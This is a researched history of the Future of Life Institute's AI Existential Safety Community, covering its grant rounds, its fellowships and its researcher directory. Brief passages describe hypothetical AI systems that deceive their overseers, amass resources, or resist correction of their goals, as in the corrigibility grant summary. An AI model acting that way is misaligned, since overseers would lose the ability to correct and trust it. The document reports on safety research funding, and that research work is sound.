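# Origins and launch of the Future of Life Institute's AI Existential Safety Community

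## What the Community is and what "AI existential safety" means

The AI Existential Safety Community ("the Community") is a public directory of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and a membership scheme for them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, opened it in autumn 2021 and runs it on its website. FLI's page, *AI Existential Safety Community*, consists mostly of names, starting with faculty. In November 2026 it listed more than sixty faculty members, nearly all with their post and university. They range from Stuart Russell at Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, to a lecturer at an observatory in Germany and a professor of ethics, law and AI in Pavia. A list of "AI researchers" below them includes PhD students and people outside universities, one of them at Google DeepMind.

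FLI invites applications from professors who want funding for their graduate students or postdocs, and from researchers who want to present their work, meet colleagues or get help with travel. It adds everyone it accepts to the public list, with their research interests and contact details. FLI describes the purpose as helping existing researchers interact and "encouraging new talent to enter the field".

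### The Future of Life Institute

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, and psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. *Our history* dates both the founding and the launch event, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to May of that year, and *Our people* lists the same five as the current board. AI was only one of the subjects at the launch. *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) is a report of the event by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, which Tallinn had also co-founded. It describes a panel chaired by the actor Alan Alda, in which the geneticist George Church, the physicist Frank Wilczek and others discussed personal genetics, AI, and how scientists can argue for safe progress.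 FLI's stated mission was similarly broad. It would support research and initiatives for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future".

FLI now describes its task, in *Our mission*, as guiding powerful new technologies so that they benefit life and do not cause disasters on the largest scale. It makes grants, presses governments and the United Nations for rules, runs public campaigns and convenes meetings. AI is its main concern but not its only one. In 2017 it rallied 3,700 scientists behind the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons and produced *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons. Of the 38 staff whom FLI names, 20 work on policy and one is titled grants manager. The staff list suggests that FLI is closer to a policy organization that also funds research, although the Community's page could easily give the opposite impression.

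### What counts as AI existential safety research

FLI uses "existential catastrophe" to mean one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential". Extinction is the clearest example. Existential risk is the risk of any such catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to popularise this broad sense, which also covers futures where people survive but cannot escape deep suffering or an entrenched bad system.

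The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) sets out which research FLI counts as AI existential safety, though FLI has used the two main clauses since 2021. One clause covers analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of what kinds of research would make one less likely. A paper qualifies if it lists a set of technical problems and argues that solving them would lower the risk, or if it argues that the existing lists are misguided. FLI also includes work that identifies which properties of an AI system make a catastrophe more or less likely, and how to measure them.

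The other clause covers technical research that "could, if successful", help humanity reduce the risk "to extremely low levels". Research can therefore qualify even if it is unlikely to succeed, as long as success would help reduce the risk that far. FLI's examples include ensuring that AI systems do not have objectives that reward deceiving their human overseers or amassing large amounts of resources. FLI also includes interpretability research, which studies how machine-learning systems work internally, to the extent that it helps determine whether a system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations could be catastrophic. This matters because a system can behave well in the situations its developers trained it on and badly in others. FLI also lists protecting advanced AI from cyberattack and building benchmarks that make the important problems easier for other researchers to work on.

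Then come the exclusions. FLI says that two kinds of work do not automatically count:

- Preventing smaller catastrophes, such as collisions between self-driving cars, or racial discrimination by software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime.
- Making AI more competent in general, for example by improving generative models or building agents that can pursue goals in surroundings they only partly observe.

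Either can still qualify if the researcher has a coherent plan for extending the work and applying it to existential risk. FLI repeats the definition to set the scope of funding in *Technical PhD Fellowships*, its page for one branch of the Buterin Fellowships (PhD and postdoctoral funding named after the donor Vitalik Buterin). FLI adds there that it considers work on smaller catastrophes valuable but out of scope, and makes no such remark about work on general competence.

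This boundary matters for FLI's grantmaking because FLI says it funds problems that are "otherwise insufficiently resourced", and neither excluded category obviously fits that description. Carmakers lose customers when their cars crash, so they have their own reasons to pay for collision avoidance, and the whole AI industry sells more competent AI. Without the exclusions, almost any machine-learning group could describe its next project as safety research, since a system that works better usually fails less often, and money that FLI meant for preventing extinction would pay for ordinary engineering. The exception for coherent plans is harder to apply. It admits researchers whose everyday topic does bear on the larger problem, but it also rewards applicants who are good at arguing for a connection, and someone at FLI has to tell the two apart.

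### Why not simply "AI safety"

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) makes the fullest early case for the phrase. Andrew Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and David Krueger was at the Mila institute in Montreal. They examined twenty-nine directions of technical research, asking how each might help humanity survive and what harm it might do. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. One reason they gave was that work relevant to survival is usually relevant to smaller problems too, and researchers explain the work in terms of those problems to be concrete.

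Critch and Krueger argued that safety and existential safety overlap, but that solving one does not guarantee the other. They considered the AI systems of 2020 too limited to threaten humanity. Those systems did raise ordinary safety problems, and a solution that still worked on far more powerful systems would help with existential safety. A solution that stopped working could be worse than useless, because it would leave people with "a false sense of security". Critch and Krueger also pointed to problems that few people think of as safety problems, such as fairness and accountability. A badly governed AI system that rejects loan applications harms individuals, but if AI gained much more influence over the world, the same failures of governance could threaten humanity's survival.

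Critch was blunter about the word itself in a September podcast interview with FLI (2020). *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post from the following month, reproduces the passage. He recalled that "AI safety" became a respectable subject around 2015 and 2016, and that people who worried about extinction began to use the term as a euphemism. He was not sure this had been a mistake, since before 2018 it was hard to discuss bad outcomes from AI at all. By 2020 he thought it was causing real trouble. He had heard several people remark that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety", which makes no sense to anyone who uses "safety" in its usual sense, which includes preventing car crashes.

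Critch objected to more than the confusion. Engineers mostly use "safety" to mean preventing acute accidents, where something goes wrong at a particular time and place. Critch thought that many of the ways to destroy a civilisation would unfold over years, as many people and systems interfered with each other, and that preventing this has as much in common with ethics as with safety engineering. He compared the problem to pollution. Nobody wants a ruined atmosphere, but each driver gains from driving and the harm falls on everyone. Similarly, many AI systems could each do what their owners want and together cause a disaster. That is also why he did not want "alignment", which usually means getting an AI system to do what a particular person or institution wants, used as a substitute for "existential safety".

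Critch illustrated the difference in scale in *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020) by imagining people running an AI operation a million times, where a single failure could mean extinction. If each run is safe with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is *p* to the power of a million. For that chance to be even 55%, *p* has to be about 0.9999994, which allows about six failures in ten million runs. Ordinary testing comes nowhere near establishing such a low failure rate. A thousand trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three in a thousand, and even that assumes the world stays the same after the test.

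Definitions of the new term still differ. Critch and Krueger's report limited it to human extinction, because extinction is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad, whereas people can argue at length about which other futures are equally bad. In an essay a few months later, Critch widened the term to cover risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, adopts that wider definition. FLI's definition is closer to Bostrom's. These differences rarely matter for a grant application on, say, deceptive AI, but they would matter for one about permanent dictatorship.

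FLI credits nobody for its definition, so saying that FLI took the phrase from Critch and Krueger would be a guess. FLI did know their report, having interviewed Critch about it a year before the Community opened, and Krueger is on the Community's faculty list. Critch also promoted the term well beyond FLI. He wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had pushed for about five years to replace "(long-term) AI safety" with "AI x-safety", where the "x" stands for "existential".

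Critch and FLI would draw the boundary slightly differently, though. In his essay, Critch scored areas of research for their helpfulness to existential safety, on a scale he called entirely subjective. Interpretability and accountability got 8 out of 10, fairness got 6, and robustness to unfamiliar situations got 1, although it sounds much more like safety. He scored neglect separately, and thought robustness was unlikely ever to be neglected because companies need it to sell their products. He argued that fairness research helps indirectly. When computer scientists show that an AI system can meet a demand from society, companies find it harder to dismiss that demand as impossible, and governments find it easier to insist on it. Critch hoped that this would in time apply to the demand that AI should not cause human extinction. FLI, by contrast, gives racial bias in crime prediction as an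 example of work that does not count by default. The two positions are compatible in principle, since Critch's argument is the sort of plan that FLI asks for. But a fairness researcher who had never thought to make that argument would fall outside FLI's scope, even though Critch would still value the work.

### From 2014 to 2026

The main dates, which come mostly from FLI's own history, are these:

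- May 2014: the five founders launch FLI at MIT.
- 2015: FLI opens its first grant programme for research on safe and beneficial AI.
- 2018: a second grant programme follows, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans on all cognitive tasks, or learn to.
- 2021: FLI begins a $25 million, multi-year programme on existential risks. The Buterin Fellowships and the Community open that autumn.
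- March 2023: FLI publishes an open letter calling for a pause on training runs larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two weeks before.
- Autumn 2026: FLI takes no new fellowship applications while it reassesses the programme.

These dates reflect three views of what FLI should do to make AI safe. The first is that research projects lack money, so FLI should find good proposals and pay named teams to carry them out. The second is that the field has too few people. Burden put the total at "only hundreds" in 2023. On this view, FLI should pay for students and help them find supervisors, including through a public list of professors. The third is that research will not be enough while AI companies set the pace, so FLI should work on public policy and keep the researchers it funds independent of those companies.

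These are emphases rather than factions, and FLI has acted on all three, often in the same year. Some of its public statements are in tension. In *Our people*, where it introduces the Community, FLI writes that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research. In *Our Position on AI* (2024), it opposes developing AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity and calls the way companies are building the most advanced systems unsafe and unaccountable.

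## Paying for research projects: the grant rounds of 2015 and 2018

A professor who wants to put a PhD student or a postdoc on a problem usually has to win money for it, and in 2015 hardly anyone funded work on the dangers of AI systems that did not exist yet. If lack of money was the obstacle, a funder offering project grants did not have to persuade anyone to change career. Professors already have labs, students and a reputation, and some would take up AI safety as soon as someone paid for it. Their colleagues might then start to see it as a normal subject.

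FLI set out this reasoning in its request for proposals (RFP), *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). It wanted to pay for research that would otherwise go undone because it was long-term, speculative or outside the mainstream. It wrote that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US military's research agency DARPA, or a company's research budget. The field was also small enough for a modest sum to change it. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), put the budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford at about $1 million a year each. FLI planned to spend $2 million a year for three years, about as much as the two institutes' combined annual budgets.

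### Puerto Rico and Musk's pledge

The 2015 grant round grew out of a conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it, and 79 people took part. FLI's page on the event, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists Stuart Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind among the scientific organisers. FLI kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing anyone's remarks without permission. The sessions covered jobs, the law, and when AI might reach human level. Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke in a session on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI able to improve itself could quickly leave human intelligence far behind. It was unusual at the time for people building AI to spend three days with people who thought it might end in disaster.

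The conference produced a document on research priorities and an open letter supporting it, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter was mild, describing the potential benefits of AI as huge and calling for research on how to get them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They included the DeepMind founders and Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Musk also signed, and the letter now has more than 11,000 signatures.

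On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for a worldwide research programme. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. Business Insider reported that, in a video about the donation, he added that AI safety should probably get much more than this.

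### The 2015 round

FLI published its call on 22 January, one week after the pledge. *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives 1 March as the first deadline, so applicants had less than six weeks. At that stage they needed only a project summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. A panel chosen by FLI screened the summaries and invited the better applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence. In late June a panel met to rank them and settle the budgets, and FLI announced the winners on 1 July.

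FLI offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams, and centre grants of up to $1.5 million for research on AI policy. Every proposal had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. It rated proposals by their expected benefit per dollar, and would accept a low chance of success if success was important enough. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, which makes sense if the aim was to bring in people from outside the field.

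Nearly 300 applicants sought grants. *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total requested as $105 million and lists 37 awards: 32 for projects, one for a centre, and four for conferences and education. About seven in eight applicants received nothing. Half of the project grants were below about $130,000, and ten were below $100,000, the approximate minimum stated in the call.

The summaries in *$11M AI safety research program launched* show that the winners had little in common beyond the general theme. Dietterich, at Oregon State University, got $200,000 to work on what he called "unknown unknowns". The AI systems he described estimate how likely various outcomes are and pick the action with the best expected result. This goes wrong when something happens that the designers never considered, because the system has no estimate for it. Dietterich proposed algorithms that would detect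 such surprises, rule out unsafe actions before looking for the best one, and ask people for help. In an Oregon State University article earlier that year, he had worried less about AI overwhelming humanity than about it failing to work, as complex engineered systems often do.

Benja Fallenstein at MIRI got $250,000 for a much more abstract project. One of its subjects was "corrigible" agents, AIs that let their programmers correct mistakes in their goals. This is hard to achieve because changing an agent's goal would stop it from pursuing the original one, which gives it a reason to resist the change. Fallenstein planned to study the problem in simplified mathematical models. The project summary, which FLI reproduces in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, compares this approach to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's derivation of the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket that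 reached space.

Other awards involved no computer science. Peter Asaro at The New School in New York got $116,974 to study who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm that its makers could not have predicted, since the law cannot hold the system itself responsible. Katja Grace's AI Impacts, a project on when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow, got $49,310. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and a smaller one from Oxford would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

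The largest award by far was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. This was more than a fifth of the money. The round paid computer scientists to try working on AI safety, but this award and the grants to MIRI also helped people already in the field continue their work.

Published totals for the round differ. Tegmark (2015) announced about $7 million in *And the winners are…*, and the annual report gives $7.1 million, but the 37 awards listed in that report add up to $6,704,830. FLI's later programme page gives $6.5 million. None of these sources explains the differences. The money available came to $7,186,000, which may be where the higher figures come from. The $6.5 million figure may reflect grants that ended early or cost less than planned, but that is a guess. The "$11M" in the title of FLI's list of projects matches Musk's full pledge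 plus the money from a second funder.

### Open Philanthropy's money and its complaints

That second funder was Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which added $1,186,000. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published on the site of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, explains why. Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Howie Lempel, read the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals because Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6 million.

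Musk's money also came with the condition that FLI spread it evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, which made short projects hard to fund. If FLI gave $300,000 to a one-year project, it would have $1.7 million for everything else in the first year. Most applicants asked for the same amount every year, so the longer projects would also use $1.7 million in each of the next two years, leaving $300,000 a year that FLI could not spend. Open Philanthropy's money let FLI fund short projects without this problem. Lempel also helped redraw the budgets of about ten projects, stretching some over a longer period.

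Open Philanthropy already wanted the grant to help recruit researchers, as well as pay for a few extra projects. It considered this the first call for proposals aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it worried that talented applicants who were turned down might feel discouraged and avoid the subject afterwards.

On the whole it was pleased. FLI had organised the conference quickly, the proposals were good considering how short the timetable was and how odd the subject, and the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety researchers. But the list of complaints was long for a page that FLI's staff had reviewed before publication:

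- Some applicants could not tell which kinds of research were eligible.
- FLI let universities keep at most 15% of a grant for overhead (the general costs of buildings and administration), and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their university.
- The timetable was compressed, and FLI had planned too little in advance and asked too few people with experience of AI funding for advice.
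- FLI's estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality had led Open Philanthropy to expect significantly more very strong ones than it found.

The complaint about budgets was the most serious. FLI emailed the finalists that it expected projects costing $250,000 to do much better than projects costing $500,000, and projects costing $100,000 to do better still. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget", it wrote. FLI had many good applications, and because overhead was so low, its grants paid for more research than federal grants of the same size. But a 15-page proposal is a lot of work for a small grant that the applicant may not get, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, though they stayed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that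 the pressure on budgets was part of the reason, but it had not been able to ask them.

It also thought that this might help explain why the round included so little on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions a deep network. In hindsight this was a serious gap, since deep learning is the basis of today's most powerful AI systems. The gap also points to a weakness in the case for project grants, which is that researchers with the best alternatives may not find it worthwhile to apply. In 2015 those researchers probably included most deep learning specialists.

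### The 2018 round

Kumar (2015) wrote in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. FLI gave a different reason for limiting the next round, which opened in December 2017, to AGI. *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) explained that more institutions and funders had entered AI safety since 2015, but many of them concentrated on the fairly immediate problems of existing systems. Few resources went to the problems that would become crucial if researchers succeeded in building AGI. FLI was again applying its original argument for project grants, that it should fund work others do not and move on when they start funding it.

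Proposals had to deal with AGI directly or explain clearly why the work was a necessary step towards making it safe and beneficial. FLI dropped the centre grants, lowered the expected size of project grants to between $50,000 and $400,000, and raised the expected share for computer science and related fields from about half to about 70%. It kept the two-stage review and the cap on overhead, and added a criterion that favoured projects involving researchers outside North America and Europe.

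FLI's *2018 Annual Report* records 181 applications. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten winners and attributes all of the money to Musk. In this round, FLI awarded half of the $4 million it had earlier set aside.

| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | nearly 300 | 181 |
| Money requested | $105 million | $47 million |
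| Awards | 37 | 10 |
| Sum of the listed awards | $6,704,830 | $2,000,036 |
| Smallest and largest project grant | $20,000 and $342,727 | $78,289 and $276,000 |
| Average project grant | about $149,000 | about $200,000 |

The average grant was larger in 2018 than in 2015, but a smaller share of applications succeeded, about one in eighteen. Two of the ten winners, Stefano Ermon at Stanford and Owain Evans at Oxford, had also won in 2015.

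Evans got $225,000 to study how people can supervise an AI system that becomes more capable than they are. Paul Christiano devised one possible solution, in which the previous version of the AI helps the human supervisor. The supervisor can split a hard question into parts, give these to the AI, and combine the answers, so that person and AI together remain more capable than the new version they are training. This works only if people can break difficult reasoning into small, mostly independent pieces. No AI in 2018 was good enough to test the whole scheme, so Evans proposed to test that assumption with people standing in for the AI, according to the abstracts in *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*.

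The Anh Han at Teesside University in England received $224,747 to model a race between AI developers. Han used evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players copy whichever strategies do well. Some developers in the model follow safety rules and others cut corners to get ahead, and the simulations show which behaviour spreads under which conditions. Han could then add rewards for compliance or punishments for breaking an agreement, and look for a combination that keeps development safe without slowing it more than necessary.

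The $250,000 grant to Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford fit less obviously into a round about AGI. She proposed to learn the preferences of different kinds of people by asking them to compare options, such as how cautiously a self-driving car should drive. Her abstract never mentions AGI. In the announcement, she described the work as helping to build AGIs that interact safely with people. That may well be true, but a carmaker could also have had reasons to fund some of it.

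### What the grants produced

In the 2018 announcement, Krakovna credited the first round with supporting over 40 papers. Open Philanthropy had earlier cited FLI's count from when the projects were eighteen months old, which was 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. The two paper counts are so close that either the grantees published little in the following year or Krakovna was using an old figure.

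Forty-three papers from 37 grants is a reasonable result when most of the projects were still running. It shows that the grantees did research that reviewers in their fields thought worth publishing, which was not certain for such an unusual subject. But a paper count cannot show that a grant caused a paper, since a professor may thank a funder for work that would have happened anyway. It also counts a paper that nobody read the same as one that started a new line of research, and it provides almost no evidence about whether AI became safer.

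Open Philanthropy judged four of the 37 projects particularly likely to help the field grow. It found nine more that it might have funded itself and that seemed unlikely to have happened without the round. It was less positive about the six policy and strategy projects. Some of them would probably have gone ahead anyway, and it probably wouldn't have wanted to fund any of them. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and Open Philanthropy thought that they too might well have done similar work without the money. It estimated that its own contribution had made the difference for about eight projects. After a year, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

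Open Philanthropy made these judgements quickly and said that it had little confidence in some of them. It also had an interest in the round, having paid for part of it. FLI's staff reviewed the text, and Daniel Dewey, who made several of the judgements, had helped FLI to run the round before he joined Open Philanthropy. These connections would tend to make the review kinder, so its criticisms deserve more trust than its praise. The review also predates the 2018 awards, so it can't show how well the narrower round worked.

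Some of the benefits may have come more from the publicity than from the grants. Open Philanthropy reported that Russell had pressed for language like FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. If agencies as large as the NSF funded AI safety, the effect could be far larger than anything FLI could fund. But the NSF official involved had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had contributed.

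Its main worry, which had grown, was that researchers would describe their proposals in the language of AI safety and then carry on with their previous work. In its 2018 call, FLI named this practice "fishing for money" and promised not to fund it, or to stop funding it on discovery. That policy is difficult to enforce when the grants are meant to attract people who previously worked on something else.

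The small budgets probably made researchers more likely to spend the grants on work already under way. Open Philanthropy was surprised to find that many of the 2015 projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. A professor cannot hire someone to start a new line of research with that amount, so the easiest way to spend it is on the lab's existing work.

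## Recruiting researchers: the new money and the launch of autumn 2021

A grant of $60,000 a year is too small to bring a new person into a field, and by 2021 FLI's president, Max Tegmark, thought that AI safety's greatest need was new people. In *Future of Life Institute's $25M Grants Program for Existential Risk Reduction* (2021), an episode of FLI's podcast, he said that other funders, such as Open Philanthropy, already had a lot of grant money for professors who wanted to work on AI safety, but "there are almost no professors who do this". Earlier in the episode he had complained that almost none of the money in AI research went into keeping AI safe. The two claims are compatible, because a tiny share of all the money in AI was still a lot for the few professors in a position to apply for it.

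The new programme's goal was therefore "to grow the talent pipeline". Tegmark did not expect it to answer the technical questions itself. FLI would pay for talented undergraduates to go on to a PhD, and for people finishing a PhD to take a well-paid postdoc. He hoped they would soon become professors, or work in companies, and train the next group. He wanted AI safety to eventually attract at least as much talent as cancer research.

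He also argued from his own career. Early on, a fellowship from the Packard Foundation had let him work for five years on questions that most of his senior colleagues considered nonsense, and he said that no other funding had affected his career as much. The story is a good argument for paying junior people directly. Students paid from a professor's project grant work on what the professor chooses, but a fellowship lets them keep working on a subject that the rest of the department finds odd.

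Daniel Filan, who led the AI part of the programme, described a more mundane obstacle in the same episode. (The machine-made transcript does not label the speakers, so this attribution relies on the host addressing each guest by name.) Researchers generally know who works on language processing or on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and they may know who cares about safety in general. Filan thought it was harder to tell "which professors are really interested in supervising work specifically on existential safety". This would be a problem even if Tegmark had exaggerated the shortage, because students cannot approach willing professors they have never heard of, but it is much easier to fix than a shortage.

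A researcher who later helped to review fellowship applications recalled in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a few Google spreadsheets of researchers existed before FLI's directory. They were hard to find, and they didn't make clear which problems the people listed cared about or whether they wanted to be known for this work. Professors apply to join FLI's directory, which shows that they want to be known for it.

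### Buterin's gift and the $25 million programme

The money for all this came from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. FLI announced a $25 million multi-year programme in *The Future of Life Institute announces grants program for existential risk reduction* (2021), a post that FLI's grantmaking page dates to 3 June 2021. In it, FLI also thanked the "Shiba Inu community", who promote a different cryptocurrency.

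FLI wanted to reduce existential risk both directly, for example by making sure that powerful AI is aligned with humanity's interests, and indirectly, by improving cooperation between countries. The indirect work covered preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and an arms race in autonomous weapons, as well as developing hopeful visions of the future that people everywhere could share. Academic funding would go to computer science, behavioural science, and policy and governance.

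FLI planned two kinds of grant. Shiba Inu Grants would fund projects in research, education or other useful activities, much as the earlier rounds had done. FLI started with the Buterin Fellowships, which would fund people. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) listed high school summer programmes, college internships, PhDs and postdocs as possibilities.

The June announcement describes only one fellowship in any detail, a three-year postdoc in "AI Safety" tentatively due to open in September. By the time it opened that autumn, FLI was using the narrower phrase "AI existential safety" and had added a PhD fellowship. The announcement also does not mention a directory of researchers, which suggests that FLI either thought of the Community over the summer or did not yet consider it worth announcing.

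The announcement also omits the size of Buterin's donation. The best evidence is in FLI's tax returns, which the news organisation ProPublica summarises in *Future Of Life Institute*. FLI received contributions of $481,825 in 2020 and $670,530,459 in 2021. The 2021 figure covers all donors, but nearly all of it must have come from Buterin, because FLI had never before taken in more than about $3.3 million in a year and describes him on its page *Finances* as its largest donor "by far".

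FLI could not spend that much, because the gift was in cryptocurrency, and the price of a token can fall far before its owner sells. It recorded a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021. *Statements of Financial Position* (2023), FLI's accounts on the German parliament's lobby register, shows another $150.8 million in investment losses for 2022. Subtracting both losses from the contributions leaves roughly $396 million. FLI granted most of this, $372.7 million, to other charitable organisations in 2022 and finished the year with net assets of $11.6 million.

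The $25 million programme was thus less than 4% of the gift's value when FLI received it, but more than fifty times FLI's total spending in 2020. FLI says that the gift was unconditional, that part of it serves as an endowment, and that Buterin has no role in FLI's decisions. The endowment does not appear in FLI's tax returns, which show net assets of only $5.1 million at the end of 2024, so another organisation presumably holds it. Musk's money had come with a fixed yearly limit, but because Buterin's had no conditions, FLI could promise a student support for an entire PhD.

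FLI also no longer needed to press applicants to cut their budgets, as it had with its finalists in 2015. When the podcast's host asked in 2021 how much money was available for the two fellowships, Filan replied that FLI probably shouldn't spend more than $25 million, but that he had no particular budget. He did not expect to run out of money for really good applicants.

### The launch

FLI does not seem to have announced the Community separately. It launched the Community alongside the fellowships, and the dates below are the best evidence of when that happened.

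- **8 September 2021:** the date that FLI's *Archives* give for the fellowships page.
- **23 September:** the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley tells its readers, in *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement*, that FLI has launched the fellowships.
- **28 and 29 September:** the dates on the profiles of at least nine professors who belong to the Community. They are Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Victor Veitch, Samuel Bowman, Roger Grosse, Michael Osborne and Tegmark himself.
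- **18 October:** the podcast episode, according to its listing on Metacast.
- **29 October and 5 November:** the deadlines for PhD and postdoctoral applicants.
- **10 December:** the date on the web copy of Gilgallon (2021), *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, which invites professors and early-career researchers to apply to the Community.

The dates on FLI's website are not always the dates of publication. The October newsletter gives 29 October as the deadline for applications, so FLI cannot have waited until December to send it. It probably went out before the podcast, which is missing from its list of new episodes but appears in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*. The web copy of Eryk (2021), *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, is also dated too late. Its date is 28 September, five days after CHAI reported the launch, but in it FLI says that it will launch the programme "in the coming weeks". The newsletter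 also advertises a job in Cambridge with a closing date of 20 September, so readers must have received it before the 28th.

CHAI's notice is the most reliable of these sources for the fellowships, since an outside organisation posted it at the time, but it does not mention the Community. The Community had launched by 18 October at the latest, when Tegmark told podcast listeners that they could already see "a bunch of friendly faces of professors" on its page. Based on the profile dates, it most likely started at the end of September, though FLI may have opened applications a little before or after that.

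### How membership and the fellowships fit together

Filan explained that professors first fill in a form saying why they are interested, and FLI lists those it thinks would make good supervisors. Students and other professors can then find them. A student interested in a professor's research contacts them and applies to FLI for a fellowship. If the application succeeds, FLI pays the student, and the professor gains a lab member without having to raise the money. Tegmark suggested that applicants use this as a selling point by asking professors whether they would like "a free postdoc or a free grad student". According to an April 2024 version of the Community's page, all fellows also become members automatically.

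Filan was most excited by the thought of someone who had only just heard that technical work might reduce the risk of extinction from AI. This person would visit FLI's website, find professors working on the problem, win a fellowship and go on to do amazing work. Filan thought FLI had a good chance of making this happen.

The arrangement also makes it harder for professors to relabel existing work as safety research, because the student arrives with funding and a topic that FLI has already judged against its definition. Postdoc applicants also need a mentor who commits in writing to support their work on AI existential safety, according to Harvard's *Future of Life Institute*, a funding notice for researchers there. Still, a supervisor has a lot of influence over what a new PhD student works on. A professor who signed up mainly for the free labour could steer the student back towards the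 lab's usual subjects, and FLI would find that hard to notice from outside.

Joining the Community does not bring a professor any money. FLI's application page lists "free students & postdocs" first among the benefits, but a student still has to win a fellowship in open competition. Mentors do not seem to need to be members, since Harvard's notice requires only someone at the host institution, typically a professor. Members are guaranteed a place on a list that applicants are likely to read.

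In 2021 Gilgallon promised members "a number of perks" without saying what they were. In 2025 a member could claim up to $3,000 a year to visit another member or attend an event on AI existential safety, if no one else would pay. FLI reviewed these requests monthly. It said it would turn down a worthwhile trip only to avoid paying for too many people to attend the same event. The sums are small, but they would matter to somebody working alone on the subject with no safety researchers nearby.

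FLI expects the list to "embolden new talent" by showing which research areas and careers are open to them. There is also some evidence that it brings existing researchers together. The Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned above credits FLI with introducing its author to Victor Veitch, one of the first nine professors listed. The author went on to apply for postdoctoral grants with Veitch, but then postponed the plan. This is a single case, from a post written to thank FLI, so it shows that the list can lead to collaborations, but not how often it does.

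### What a fellow costs

The 2021 PhD fellowship paid tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, plus $10,000 a year for research expenses such as travel and computing. Elsewhere, FLI adjusted the stipend to local conditions. It also offered short-listed candidates a refund of their application fees for up to five PhD programmes, and an information session on which research groups might suit them. Postdocs got $80,000 a year and the same amount for research expenses. At first, as CHAI reported, the PhD fellowship was only for people starting in 2022. By early October, FLI had opened it to existing students who lacked the funding to work on existential safety.

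*AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, another notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the length of the PhD fellowship as five years, with an extension possible. A fellow on the full stipend therefore costs:

5 × ($40,000 + $10,000) = $250,000, before tuition and fees.

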